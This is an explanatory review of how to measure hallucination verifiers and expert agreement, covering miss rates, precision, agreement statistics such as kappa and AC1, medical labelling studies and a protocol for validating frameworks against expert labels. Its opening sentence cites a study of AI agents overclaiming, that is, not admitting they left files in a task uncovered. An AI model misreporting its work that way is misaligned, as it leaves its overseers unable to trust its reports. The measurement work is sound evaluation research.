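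A judge can also be much more consistent. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 judged 774 cases in which an AI agent hadn't covered all the files in its task, deciding eight times per case whether the agent had admitted this. All eight verdicts agreed in 91.1% of cases. None of these three tests involved checking claims against documents, so they show only that how much verdicts vary depends heavily on the judge and the task.

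A consistent verifier can still be wrong. In *Beyond Verdicts*, Ghafoor, Manzoor and Hou (2026) gave models 84 false claims, each misrepresenting a real scientific study. When Claude Opus 4.7 had the full study and detailed instructions, its verdict on each claim was the same in all three runs, but it labelled only about 45% of the claims incorrect, so repeating the check would not have caught the rest.

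### What the verifier missed

The audit of flags can't show how many false claims the verifier accepted. To estimate this, Masimov and colleagues had GPT-5.4 recheck a sample of 300 claims that the verifier had labelled supported. GPT-5.4 disputed 11 of them. The internist then reviewed those 11 and a random 89 of the other 289, without seeing either model's verdict. Three of the 11 claims were wrong, as were two of the 89.

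That is five errors in 100 claims, but 5% would be too high an estimate, because the review deliberately included every disputed claim. To correct for this, each group's error rate has to be weighted by the group's share of the original 300:

(289/300) × (2/89) + (11/300) × (3/11) = 0.0216 + 0.0100 = 0.032

The estimated miss rate is therefore 3.2% of accepted claims. It rests on only five errors, so the 95% confidence interval is wide, from 0.7% to 6.7%. (Masimov and colleagues warn that the unweighted figure would be about three times too high, but 5% is only about 1.6 times 3.2%.)

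All five errors were close to correct. Two came from different answers that both gave the threshold for an atrial high-rate episode as 175 instead of 170. Another was a recommendation upgraded to the strongest class.

The verifier accepted 14,274 claims, so a miss rate of 3.2% corresponds to about 452 missed errors. It caught 284. On these figures its overall recall was about 39%, with a confidence interval of 23% to 75%. The two error counts are not fully comparable, because the internist judged whether accepted claims were clinically correct, while the audit of flags checked whether flagged claims contradicted the records.

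The verifier flagged 606 of 14,880 claims, so the published hallucination rate would have been 4.1%. Removing the 322 wrong flags and adding the estimated 452 missed hallucinations gives 736, or 4.9%. The two rates are close because the wrong flags and the misses nearly cancel out.

Trusting the verifier would roughly double the count of detected hallucinations, as Masimov and colleagues warn, but not necessarily the overall hallucination rate, because the verifier also misses some. Given the confidence interval for those misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 8.4%, so the published score could be too high or too low.

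Individual flags matter more if someone acts on them. In this study, GPT-5.4 rewrote the claims that the verifier had refuted. The 75 distinct claims in the "verifier error" class were correct before the rewrite, and 15 of them were wrong after it.

The misses also affect the study's most encouraging result, that only 1.7% of final answers contained a genuine error, because that figure counts only errors the verifier was still flagging at the end. If the verifier missed about 452 errors in 1,920 answers, there was roughly one undetected error for every four answers.

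### Why rare errors lead to bad flags

The verifier wrongly flagged only about 322 of 14,144 sound claims, or 2.3%. More than half of its flags were still wrong because sound claims outnumbered hallucinations by about 19 to 1.

Let *p* be the share of claims that are hallucinations, *r* the verifier's recall and *f* the share of sound claims that it wrongly flags. Then

precision = pr / (pr + (1 − p)f)

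With p = 0.049, r = 0.39 and f = 0.023, precision is about 47%, as in the audit. If a better model is tested and only 1% of its claims are hallucinations, precision falls to about 15%, assuming the verifier's recall and false-flag rate stay the same. So if an evaluator keeps the same verifier while the tested models improve, a larger share of the verifier's flags will be wrong.

The same formula explains why a precision figure from one test may not hold in another. If a test set contains many planted errors, most flags will be right even if the verifier is fairly inaccurate.

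### Is cardiology unusual?

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) reports slightly lower precision in everyday material. It compares a verifier's flags with the passages that RAGTruth's annotators had marked as unsupported. The verifier, Qwen2.5-32B, flagged 2,584 claims, of which 1,035 overlapped a marked passage, giving a precision of 40%. Its recall was 86%.

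The verifier gave each claim a probability of being supported, and the researchers tried cut-offs from 0.1 to 0.9. Changing the cut-off didn't help much, as precision stayed between 33% and 46%. Some apparent false flags may come from the approximate method used to match claims to marked passages.

This verifier wrongly flagged 27% of sound claims, more than ten times the rate in the cardiology study. Its precision was still similar because it caught most of the hallucinations and because hallucinations were more common, at 17% of claims. They were more common because the researchers had selected answers that another detector had flagged as faulty.

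A more thorough search can reduce false flags. *DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on long research reports. SAFE, which reads short search extracts, often treated a claim as unsupported when it failed to find the evidence. The paper's own system, DeepFact-Eval, reads whole documents and asks follow-up questions about them.

The published scores are for the "supported" label, but they also imply how often an "unsupported" flag was right:

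| Verifier | Model | Flags that were right | Unsupported claims caught |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SAFE | GPT-4.1 | about 46% | about 80% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-4.1 | about 79% | about 75% |
| DeepFact-Eval | GPT-5 | about 86% | about 80% |

SAFE and DeepFact-Eval used the same model in the first two rows, so most of the improvement came from the search procedure. That procedure cost $1.16 per claim with GPT-4.1. Checking all 14,880 cardiology claims at that price would cost over $17,000, whereas the model calls for the whole cardiology pipeline cost about $35.

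The 86% also depends heavily on the test set, where almost 40% of claims were unsupported, partly because the researchers had planted 120 errors. DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 wrongly flagged about 8% of the supported claims. If it had the same recall and false-flag rate on the cardiology answers, where about 5% of claims were hallucinations, only about a third of its flags would be right.

Checking each flag a second time may be a cheaper remedy. In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) had GPT-5 look for objective mistakes in published AI papers, then used it again to remove false alarms. They read 316 of the remaining flags and confirmed 263, a precision of 83%. The system also found 60% of the 90 mistakes they planted in five papers. They didn't report the precision without the second check, and finding mistakes in a paper is a different task from judging every claim in an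 answer. But the result shows that most flags can be right when errors are common enough.

### Gaps and mistakes in the evidence

Gaps in the body of knowledge produced only 8% of the flags in the cardiology study, but they can be a much bigger problem. In *AgenticFinBench*, Zhou, He and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents on 230 requests for financial information and analysis. They first checked whether each claim had support in the agent's trace, which records the material it retrieved and the calculations it ran. They then looked for outside evidence on the unsupported claims.

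If the researchers had stopped after the first check and flagged every unsupported claim, 43% to 91% of the flagged claims, depending on the agent, would have been ones that outside evidence confirmed. The 91% was for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In one answer, it correctly explained that the cost of capital includes the interest lenders charge and the return investors expect. Nothing it had retrieved defined the term, so a check against the trace alone would have flagged the explanation.

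The trace could also support a false claim. A DeepSeek agent reported that inflation averaged roughly 3% a year from 1915 to 1970. This matched the reading notes it had found, but the figure in the book they summarised was about 2.5%. AgenticFinBench doesn't count this as a hallucination because the agent had support for the claim, although the benchmark's quality score can still penalise the error.

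The outside check agreed well with financial experts, with a kappa of 0.82 on 1,372 claims. But across the whole benchmark, the check refuted only about 2% of the claims it received, so the sample probably contained about 30 refuted claims. The kappa mainly reflects how well the system distinguished confirmed claims from uncertain ones, and is weaker evidence that flagged claims are really false.

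Wording can mislead verifiers even when the evidence is complete. *Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) tested five older verifiers on 14 sets of claims with source documents. The verifiers often rejected sound claims that heavily paraphrased the source and accepted false ones that copied most of its words. They would probably miss an error such as 175 in place of 170 in a sentence copied from a guideline.

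Two of the best verifiers had nearly the same balanced accuracy, 77.4% and 76.2%, but they flagged different claims. On five of the 14 sets, fewer than half of the claims flagged by either verifier were flagged by both. Choosing between verifiers with similar overall accuracy can therefore change which answers look faulty.

### Could the audit be wrong?

GPT-4.1-mini was an inexpensive verifier, and a stronger model might have wrongly flagged fewer claims. Masimov and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5.4 the same 606 flagged claims and the same retrieved passages.

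| Audit label | Flags | GPT-5.4 also refuted the claim |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True hallucination | 284 | 234 |
| Verifier error | 235 | 113 |
| Correct by another source | 50 | 21 |
| Correct by another guideline version | 37 | 15 |

Keeping only the 383 flags on which both models agreed would raise precision from 47% to 61% but would miss 50 true hallucinations. Across all the flags and a sample of 300 accepted claims, the two models agreed on 74.2% of verdicts, with a kappa of 0.505. GPT-5.4 also wrote the answers, so when judging them it may have repeated some of its own mistakes and accepted false claims.

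The 113 "verifier errors" that both models refuted are harder to interpret, because the models may have misread the passages in the same way or the audit may have missed some real hallucinations. The internist reviewed only the 62 distinct claims that the audit had provisionally labelled true hallucinations, and moved three to another class. Because this review did not cover claims labelled "verifier error", it could lower the number of true hallucinations but not raise it.

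If all 113 were really hallucinations, precision would be 66%. A third of the flags would still be wrong, so the main finding would hold, but it would no longer be true that fewer than half of the flags were correct. The internist was one of the paper's three authors, and no second clinician checked the labels or the accepted claims.

Many human labels in other fact-checking tests are doubtful. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) ran four models on 1,749 examples from 14 benchmarks. At least one model disagreed with the human label on about 40% of them. Judge models then removed the disagreements with weak reasoning, which left 344 for people to inspect. The original label was wrong in 117 of these and the model was wrong in 68. The other 159 were ambiguous.

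The 344 cases are not typical, because the filter kept the disagreements for which the models' arguments were strongest. Even so, the 276 wrong or ambiguous labels are about 39% of all the roughly 700 disagreements. Correcting the wrong labels and removing the ambiguous cases moved MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, from second to fifth place among nine verifiers.

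## How far do experts agree on what is a hallucination?

The cardiology audit relied on one internist, so another doctor checking the same claims might have found a different error rate. Measuring how much the choice of expert matters requires several people to label the same statements independently, as they did in two studies of medical text. In both, the labellers gave most statements the same label but often disagreed about which ones were errors.

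### Three clinicians per statement

Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, tested a program that checks summaries of hospital stays against the patient's own records. For each of 100 patients, they took the summary a doctor wrote when the patient left hospital and had a language model, Llama 3.1 70B, write a second one from the patient's notes.

VeriFact splits each account into either sentences or single claims, and splits the patient's notes in the same way. For each statement, it retrieves up to 50 items from the notes that seem relevant. Llama then labels the statement

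- "supported" if the notes fully support it
- "not supported" if they contradict it or support only part of it
- "not addressed" if they don't mention it.

VeriFact accepted 27 of the 30 claims from one model-written account. It labelled the claim that the patient was intubated because of worsening septic shock "not supported", because the notes gave a procedure as the reason. It labelled the claim that he arrived with vomiting "not addressed".

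To test the program, 25 clinicians labelled 13,290 statements, with three clinicians labelling each one. They could search the patient's notes but didn't know whether a person or a model had written the account. The work took 1,618 hours, or about two and a half minutes per label. The table shows how often two clinicians gave the same statement the same label, averaged over all pairs.

| | Claims, model-written | Sentences, model-written | Claims, human-written | Sentences, human-written |
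| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All statements | 88.5% | 84.7% | 73.3% | 66.6% |
| At least one clinician chose "not supported" | 34.0% | 31.4% | 33.2% | 32.1% |
| At least one clinician chose "not addressed" | 31.1% | 30.8% | 45.7% | 50.7% |

Experts agreed more on claims than on sentences, probably because a sentence gets only one label even when it contains both a supported and an unsupported fact. Human-written accounts were harder to judge because their writers had spoken to patients and colleagues and had seen notes that aren't in the public dataset, so the available records often couldn't confirm what they wrote. In addition, about a fifth of the human-written sentences were instructions, questions or fragments, which are neither true nor false.

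Two experts with the same medical knowledge can read the same record and choose different labels if only one of them assumes the record is complete. VeriFact's instructions give the example of a claim that a patient is allergic to penicillin, when the record lists allergies to latex and cefazolin (a different antibiotic). According to the instructions, the correct label is "not addressed", but a clinician who assumes that the allergy list is complete could reasonably treat the claim as contradicted.

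### What the 34% means

The table includes only statements that at least one person flagged, which automatically lowers agreement, so it does not show that clinicians agree on only a third of hallucinations.

Three clinicians form three pairs. All three pairs match if the clinicians choose the same label, one pair matches (33%) if they split two to one, and none match if each chooses a different label. Selecting statements with at least one "not supported" label removes every statement that all three called "supported", which is where most of the agreement was, but keeps every split that involves "not supported". Among the selected statements, agreement is above 33% only when all three clinicians chose "not supported".

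Average agreement of 34% is close to what random labelling would produce. If three people each flagged 5% of statements at random, their average agreement on the statements with at least one flag would be just over 33%. If the clinicians had all flagged the same statements, it would have been 100%.

All three clinicians rarely agreed that a statement was "not supported". According to the published counts, at least one clinician chose that label for 3,402 statements. These include the 478 statements on which all three chose different labels, because a three-way split uses every label once. From these counts and the agreement rates in the table, it follows that all three chose "not supported" for only 4% to 8% of the 3,402. Most of the rest were two-to-one splits.

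Clinicians agreed more often on the label "Not addressed" in human-written text (46% and 51%) than in model-written text (slightly below 33%). The human-written accounts contained many details missing from the available notes, and the clinicians often agreed that they were missing. Such details were rare in model-written text.

### What rare errors do to agreement statistics

Chung and colleagues also report Gwet's AC1, an alternative to Cohen's kappa. Their AC1 is 0.88 for all claims in model-written text but 0.09 for those with at least one "not supported" label. Selecting only claims with such a label lowers AC1, just as it lowers percentage agreement. The 0.88 is harder to interpret, because AC1 can be high even when experts hardly agree about errors.

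Suppose two experts each read 1,000 claims and flag 50 as hallucinations, but only 20 of the flagged claims are the same.

| | Second expert flags the claim | Second expert accepts it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First expert flags the claim | 20 | 30 |
| First expert accepts it | 30 | 920 |

They agree on 940 claims, or 94%. Kappa and AC1 use the same formula but calculate chance agreement, pₑ, differently.

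For kappa, chance agreement is

pₑ = 0.05² + 0.95² = 0.905

κ = (0.94 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.37

For AC1, with π as the average share of claims that the experts flag, chance agreement is

pₑ = 2π(1 − π) = 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.095

AC1 = (0.94 − 0.095) / (1 − 0.095) = 0.93

AC1 is based on the idea that experts agree by chance only when they are guessing. If nearly all their labels are the same, the formula treats guessing as rare and subtracts little for chance agreement. Kappa subtracts a lot in the same case, because it is based on the idea that two people who accept almost everything will agree most of the time even if their few flags are random.

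Two other cases show what each statistic is sensitive to.

| | Raw agreement | Kappa | AC1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Each expert flags 50 claims, 20 of them shared | 94% | 0.37 | 0.93 |
| Each expert flags 50 claims at random | about 90.5% | about 0 | about 0.90 |
| Each expert flags 500 claims, 470 of them shared | 94% | 0.88 | 0.88 |

When errors are rare, two experts who each flag a few claims at random still get an AC1 of about 0.90. AC1's defenders think it unfair that kappa can be very low for people who give almost every item the same label. Their complaint is reasonable if the aim is to measure how often labels match, but a hallucination test depends on whether experts can identify the same errors, and kappa measures that better. However, when errors are few, relabelling a handful of claims can change kappa a lot.

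Chung and colleagues chose AC1 because it is less affected when some labels are used much more often than others, and they don't report kappa. But both statistics depend only on raw agreement and how often clinicians used each label, so the published figures limit what kappa could be. Kappa for several raters is no more than about 0.32 for claims in model-written text and about 0.48 for claims in human-written text.

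AC1 is higher for model-written claims (0.88 against 0.64), but kappa is higher for human-written ones. Clinicians gave matching labels more often on the model-written text mainly because they called almost everything in it "supported". They seem to have agreed better on the problems in the human-written text. Approved researchers could calculate the exact values from the individual labels, available as *MIMIC-III-Ext-VeriFact-BHC* (2026).

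### Does VeriFact check records better than clinicians?

In *VeriFact*, the program's agreement was up to 92.7% for sentences, compared with 84.7% for clinicians, and 88.8% for claims, compared with 88.5% for clinicians. The abstract compares the program's figure for sentences with the clinicians' figure for claims, and suggests that VeriFact exceeds the average clinician's ability to check text against a medical record.

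The comparison also uses two different standards, because the researchers compared clinicians with one another but compared VeriFact with the majority label, after other physicians had settled the three-way splits. A majority vote removes some individual mistakes, so it is easier to agree with than a single clinician.

Agreement between pairs of clinicians can be roughly converted into agreement with the majority of three. When three clinicians split two to one, only one of the three pairs agrees, but two of the three clinicians match the majority. So if two clinicians agree on a share *A* of statements on average, and we ignore three-way splits, a clinician matches the majority on an average share of (1 + *A*) / 2.

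| | Clinicians with one another | Clinicians with the majority, estimated | VeriFact with the majority, best result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claims, model-written | 88.5% | 94% | 88.8% |
| Sentences, model-written | 84.7% | 92% | 92.7% |
| Claims, human-written | 73.3% | 87% | 64.9% |
| Sentences, human-written | 66.6% | 83% | 66.8% |

The middle column overstates how well the clinicians did, because each clinician's vote helped decide the majority. A clinician who hadn't voted would probably score between the first two columns. By that estimate, VeriFact did as well as a clinician or slightly better on model-written sentences. It was at the bottom of the clinicians' range on model-written claims and human-written sentences, and clearly below that range on human-written claims.

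Chung and colleagues tried 72 set-ups for each type of text, varying how VeriFact searched the notes, how many items it retrieved and how it presented them. The 92.7% comes from the best-scoring set-up, which was chosen and scored on the same labels, so it could do a little worse on new patients.

The label "supported" was also so common that high percentage agreement is easy to reach. The published agreement figures imply that at least 90% of the labels clinicians gave to model-written claims were "supported". A program that marked every claim "supported" would probably match the majority at least as often as VeriFact did, even though it would find no errors.

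### VeriFact's results by label

VeriFact recognised supported statements well. Its main weakness was in distinguishing "not supported" from "not addressed". It used "not supported" more often than the clinicians did, and in one of its best set-ups it never labelled a model-written sentence "not addressed".

Merging the two negative labels raised its best agreement on human-written claims from 64.9% to 79.2%, and on human-written sentences from 66.8% to 78.5%. Merging them made almost no difference for model-written text, where both labels were rare. The distinction can matter to a doctor reviewing a draft, because a contradiction probably needs correcting, while a detail in the draft that is missing from the notes could be an invention or something the doctor has just learned from the patient.

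The number of items VeriFact retrieved had a large effect on how often it agreed with the majority. For model-written claims, one of its best set-ups agreed on 70.9% of claims when it retrieved five items and 88.8% when it retrieved 50. With too few items, it presumably rejected true claims because it hadn't found the evidence.

The order of the items could also change a verdict. One claim was that a patient became confused after taking Ambien, a sleeping pill, instead of methadone. VeriFact retrieved seven items, including a nurse's note that he had mixed up the drugs and two physicians' notes that attributed the confusion to an infection. The verdict was "not supported" when the items were in order of relevance and "supported" when they were in order of time. Neither order was consistently better across all statements. A clinician might also hesitate over this claim, because the notes establish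 that he took the wrong drug and was confused but give another cause for the confusion.

### What first readers miss

The clinicians in VeriFact's test received one statement at a time, but readers normally see a whole answer, where errors are easier to miss. In *Beyond Majority Vote*, Cecil and Freedman (2026) studied 541 chatbot answers to questions about cystic fibrosis and children's infections. The questions were realistic, but a language model wrote them and a researcher chose which to use. In 140 cases, the researchers told the chatbot to insert an error.

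Twenty people did the first round of labelling: eight medical experts, six students training for medical professions and six AI researchers. They rated each answer as a whole, then marked each section (usually a paragraph or list item) that contained an error. Most answers had several labellers, and 1,741 sections with factual claims had at least two labels.

Cecil and Freedman measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which compares the disagreement that occurred with the disagreement expected if the same labels were shuffled at random:

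α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Here Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the expected disagreement. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. With two raters, two labels and many items, alpha is close to kappa when both raters flag about the same share of items. Alpha is useful here because it works when the number of raters varies between items, and it can treat a disagreement between "accurate" and "mostly accurate" as less serious than one between "accurate" and "inaccurate".

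The section labels formed 13,217 pairs, each containing two people's labels for the same section. The two labels differed in 2,045 pairs, so the observed disagreement, Dₒ, is 15.5%. About 10.1% of the labels in these pairs were "error", so shuffling the labels at random would produce disagreement in about 18.2% of pairs (2 × 0.101 × 0.899). Alpha is therefore 1 − 15.5/18.2, or about 0.15. Alpha for the ratings of whole answers was 0.16.

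When one person flagged a section, another person who had read it agreed only about 23% of the time. All the annotators flagged the same section in six of the 1,741 cases. Raw agreement on sections was 85%, and AC1 for the same pairs would be about 0.81, so those two figures alone could make the labels seem reliable.

### Experts, fact-checkers and a judge model

Low agreement could mean that some people had flagged sound sections or that others had overlooked errors. To find out, Cecil and Freedman first had GPT-5 check every section with factual claims. They then sent 834 sections for further review:

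- 402 on which the annotators disagreed
- 389 that only GPT-5 had flagged
- 35 that were supposed to contain an inserted error but that nobody had flagged
- 8 that annotators had flagged and GPT-5 had not.

General practitioners reviewed the flagged sections using their own knowledge. Separately, people with fact-checking skills looked for evidence on medical websites and in other published sources. Both groups saw the comments from whoever had flagged each section.

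Most of the disputed sections seemed to contain errors, so the main problem was that annotators overlooked them. Measured against the practitioners' verdicts, an individual first-round annotator found only 21% of the known errors. GPT-5 found 71%, but missed some that people had caught.

Medical training didn't prevent these omissions. The medical experts in the first round found 12% of the known errors, compared with 22% for students and 37% for AI researchers. The groups labelled different sections, so these rates aren't directly comparable, but looking things up may have helped more than knowing the field. The students and AI researchers had to find at least one source for each answer, while the experts could rely on memory.

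Some of the errors were also "missed" because the rules changed. First-round annotators didn't have to check references, but the practitioners' instructions counted a non-existent publication as a minor error. About a fifth of the sections the practitioners judged wrong had a comment about citations.

The reviewers disagreed too. On 114 sections that two practitioners reviewed, they agreed 81% of the time, but alpha was 0.05. Two fact-checkers agreed on 67% of 203 sections, with an alpha of about 0.15. The practitioners' alpha was low because nearly all their verdicts were "error", so they would often have agreed by chance, and they rarely agreed that a section was sound. The sample was small, and every section was reviewed because something about it was doubtful, so agreement on ordinary sections could be higher.

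Practitioners and fact-checkers gave the same verdict on 73% of the 834 sections, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.18. In 18%, only the practitioner found an error, and in 9%, only the fact-checker did. In one case, the chatbot answered that Rocky Mountain spotted fever, an infection spread by ticks, can cause long-term fatigue and dizziness in teenagers. The practitioner accepted this as a possible complication, but the fact-checker found no mention of it on major clinics' websites and called it a fabrication. A rare complication that doctors know about may not appear on a page for patients, so its absence there is weak evidence that it doesn't exist.

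Matching verdicts can also hide disagreement. In an answer about a teenager with cystic fibrosis, the chatbot said such patients typically need 200–300% of the usual calories. Both reviewers found a major error in the section. The fact-checker cited a children's hospital that recommends 30–50% more calories than other teenagers need, so the chatbot's figure was far too high. The practitioner thought many children with the disease do need two to three times as much, but agreed with most of the other objections to the section. An agreement statistic counts this as a match, although the two would have corrected the answer differently.

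### Suggestions change what experts find

The practitioners gave an opinion before and after reading the comments. In 65% of their first judgements, they said there was an error, and the comments led them to find one in a further 20%. In 12% of their first judgements, they said they would need to do more research. After reading the comments, they decided without doing that research that there was an error in all but two of those cases.

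Some of these changes were clearly improvements. In one answer, the chatbot listed Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis together as causes of greasy stools. The practitioner saw nothing wrong until GPT-5 commented that ulcerative colitis affects only the colon and doesn't usually cause greasy stools. The practitioner then admitted the mistake and called it a major error.

But the same process could make an expert accept a plausible objection that is wrong. The instructions added to this risk by asking the practitioners to assume the comments were correct when they reconsidered their verdicts. Because the comments always pointed to possible errors, they could mostly push verdicts toward finding errors. The 85% is therefore not an estimate of what practitioners would have found on their own, and the first-round annotators' low score partly reflects the help practitioners got from the comments.

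### The same detector at 2% and 90%

These choices can completely change how good a detector looks. The table shows GPT-5's performance against three sets of reference labels.

| Reference labels | Sections | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only sections on which all first-round annotators agreed | 1,339 | 2% | 83% |
| With practitioners' verdicts added | 1,730 | 90% | 71% |
| With fact-checkers' verdicts added | 1,688 | 90% | 80% |

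GPT-5's answers were the same for all three sets. With the first set, it looks useless because almost everything it flags counts as a false alarm. Its recall looks good, but that set has only six errors, of which GPT-5 found five. With the other two sets, nine out of ten flags are right.

However, the 90% is too generous, because GPT-5's own flags determined many of the sections that the reviewers saw, and the reviewers read its comments. When Cecil and Freedman ran GPT-5 nine more times, its median precision was 81–82% and its recall 67–74%, depending on the reviewers. Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash, which had played no part in choosing the sections, had a precision of 81–83% and a recall of 59–65%. These figures may be slightly too low, since nobody reviewed the new flags. Recall is also less reliable because the reference labels lack most of the errors that neither people nor GPT-5 noticed.

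They also tested MedExpert, an existing set of expert-labelled chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. They picked 124 sections where GPT-5 disagreed with the published labels. GPT-5 had flagged errors in 65 sections that the dataset treated as correct, and practitioners found errors in 51 of them (78%). In the other 59, the dataset recorded an error that GPT-5 had not flagged, and practitioners confirmed the error in only 32.

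This is partly a difference in definition, because MedExpert focused on errors that could harm a patient. A mistake about the use of stirrups during amniocentesis (a test of the fluid around the fetus) probably wouldn't harm a patient, but wrong advice about how much bleeding is normal afterwards could. The sections were also chosen because of a disagreement, so the result doesn't mean most of MedExpert's labels are wrong.

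Asking experts to rate a whole answer doesn't avoid these problems. In Cecil and Freedman's data, the correlation between an answer's overall accuracy rating and its share of faulty sections was only −0.39. Most answers with at least three sections and the highest possible rating had an error in at least one section.

### When the answer is settled first

Annotators agree much more on short questions with established answers. The two Helsinki annotators, who had reference answers and could search the web, reached a kappa of 0.81.

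In *HalluTruthQA-4K*, Bekhouche, Bouchekif and colleagues (2026) went further to remove sources of disagreement before labelling began. Experts wrote 4,000 Arabic questions on Islamic knowledge, history, science and geography, and checked each reference answer against books and other reliable sources. They revised or dropped any question that was ambiguous or had several defensible answers. An expert in each field then labelled a model's responses, using written rules for difficult cases. For example, a date could follow either the Islamic or the Western calendar, and a correct answer with one false supporting detail counted as a hallucination.

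The responses were also more evenly split between those with hallucinations (44.7%) and those without. For the same raw agreement, this split gives a much higher kappa than a dataset with few errors would.

Dropping disputed questions makes sense if the aim is to compare detectors on clear cases. But the resulting agreement is weak evidence of how experts would handle questions like the one about spotted fever, which would have had to be revised or removed under these rules.

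Labels can also differ between datasets even when annotators agree well within each one. *Halluscoring 2026* (Alansari, Bouchekif and colleagues, 2026) describes a competition for hallucination detectors that combined HalluTruthQA with a second Arabic dataset, HalluScore. HalluScore's two annotators counted a false claim as a hallucination if it was presented as fact, but treated a wrong answer that expressed uncertainty as an ordinary error. HalluTruthQA's rules have no clear exception for hesitant answers, so the same wrong answer could get different labels in the two datasets.

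The detector that won on new questions had an AUROC of 0.94 on development data from both datasets but only 0.77 on the final test, which used HalluScore alone. Alansari and colleagues attribute the drop mainly to harder questions, since HalluScore's questions were selected because they consistently caused models to hallucinate. The different treatment of uncertain answers may also have contributed, because a detector that had learned to flag every wrong answer would also flag wrong answers that HalluScore's annotators did not label as hallucinations.

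## How can a framework be validated against expert labels?

Experts often disagree about individual claims, but an evaluator can still use their labels to measure how often a framework is wrong. The number and kind of labels needed depend on the purpose of the test.

A framework can be good enough for one use and useless for another. An editor who deletes every flagged sentence needs the individual verdicts to be right. A tester who publishes a hallucination rate can tolerate wrong verdicts if someone has counted them and adjusted the rate to account for them. A buyer choosing between two models needs the framework to make each kind of mistake equally often on both, or needs separate expert labels for each model.

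### Collecting the labels

1. Write down the criterion, the body of knowledge and its edition before anyone labels a claim. In Cecil and Freedman's study of chatbot answers, some labels differed only because the practitioners had to count invented references as errors and the first annotators did not.
2. Hide the framework's verdicts from the experts, and mix flagged claims with accepted ones. In the same study, comments that pointed to possible mistakes changed many of the practitioners' verdicts.
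3. Sample at random from both the flagged and the accepted claims. Labels for flagged claims give the precision but reveal nothing about missed hallucinations. The sample should cover many different answers, since claims from one answer often share a mistake.
4. Have a second expert label part of each group independently. The agreement between the two experts is the baseline for judging the framework's agreement with either of them.
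5. Record the evidence for each label, and let experts answer "cannot tell". Experts who must choose between true and false will sometimes guess, and the evaluator can't separate the guesses from the findings afterwards.
6. Settle disagreements by having the experts compare evidence, or by asking a third expert, but keep the original labels. The evaluator can then calculate the score from each expert's labels as well as from the final ones, and report how much it changes.
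7. Set aside some answers, with all their claims, and don't use them to adjust prompts or cut-offs. Otherwise the result may look better than it would on new answers, as VeriFact's best agreement probably did.
8. Label a new sample after any change to the tested model, the verifier, its prompt or the body of knowledge. A better model may make subtler mistakes, and a new edition of a guideline can make a true claim false.

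### From 20% to 12.4%

Suppose a framework checks 1,000 claims and flags 200. Experts label random samples of 100 flagged claims and 200 accepted ones.

| | Claims | Labelled by experts | Found false | Estimated false in the whole group |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 200 | 100 | 50 | 100 |
| Accepted | 800 | 200 | 6 | 24 |

The estimated number of false claims is 124, so the hallucination rate is 12.4%, not 20%. Precision is 50%, and recall is 100/124, or 81%. Pooling the labels would give 56 false claims out of 300, or 18.7%, which is too high because the experts labelled half of the flagged claims but only a quarter of the accepted ones.

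For a confidence interval, let N be the number of claims in a group, n the number that experts labelled and p the share they found false. The variance of the estimated number of false claims in that group is

N² × (1 − n/N) × p(1 − p) / n.

This is 50 for the flagged claims and about 70 for the accepted ones. The square root of their sum is 10.9, so the 95% interval is 124 ± 21 claims, or 10.3% to 14.5%.

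The accepted claims contribute more than half of the uncertainty, although only 3% of those sampled were false. Each error found among them counts as four claims in the total, compared with two for an error among the flagged claims. If the experts had used the same 300 labels to check all 200 flagged claims and only 100 accepted ones, the interval would have been wider, at ± 25 claims.

Recall depends even more on those six errors. A 95% interval for 6 in 200 runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%, or between 11 and 51 missed hallucinations. Recall could therefore be from 66% to 90%, even if the number of correct flags were known exactly.

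"Cannot tell" labels add another kind of uncertainty. If the experts had given that label to eight more of the 200 accepted claims, those eight would represent 32 claims, and the rate could be as high as 15.6% before allowing for sampling error.

The interval of 10.3% to 14.5% applies only to these 1,000 claims. It widens to about 9.4% to 15.4% for everything the model might write on similar questions, and widens further if errors cluster in particular answers.

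The framework saved the experts some work. Labeling 300 claims chosen at random from the whole set would give an interval of ± 31 claims, and matching the framework's ± 21 would take about 475 labels.

### Reusing the error rates for another model

Suppose the framework flags 15% of a second model's claims, and the evaluator can't afford more expert labels. The evaluator could assume that half of the flagged claims and 3% of the accepted ones are false, as for the first model. That gives an estimated hallucination rate of 10.1%.

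The evaluator could instead reuse the framework's sensitivity and specificity. Sensitivity is another name for recall, here 0.806. Specificity is the share of sound claims that the framework accepts, here 776 of 876, or 0.886. If θ is the true hallucination rate, the flagged share p should be

p = sensitivity × θ + (1 − specificity) × (1 − θ)

and therefore

θ = (p + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

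For the second model, this gives 0.036 / 0.692, or 5.2%, about half the other estimate.

The two answers differ because precision falls when hallucinations become rarer, even if the framework works as before. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) therefore recommends the correction by sensitivity and specificity that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for disease screening. In simulations where only the true rate changed between the expert-labelled set and the test set, only this correction stayed unbiased of the methods compared.

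However, the correction needs many expert labels. By Lee and colleagues' formula, at a hallucination rate of 50%, a framework with equal sensitivity and specificity needs at least 85% on both before the corrected estimate can be more precise than a simple count from the same number of expert labels. At a rate of 5%, it needs about 96%. The framework in the worked example is well below these levels, and the correction would need about twice as many expert labels as the simple count. It is worthwhile only if the evaluator can reuse the labels for several models.

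The correction can also give a negative hallucination rate. The framework in the example flags 11.4% of sound claims, so this would happen if it flagged only 10% of a third model's claims. The formula's denominator, sensitivity + specificity − 1, is called Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect framework and 0 for one that flags at random. When it is small, the formula magnifies any error in the other numbers.

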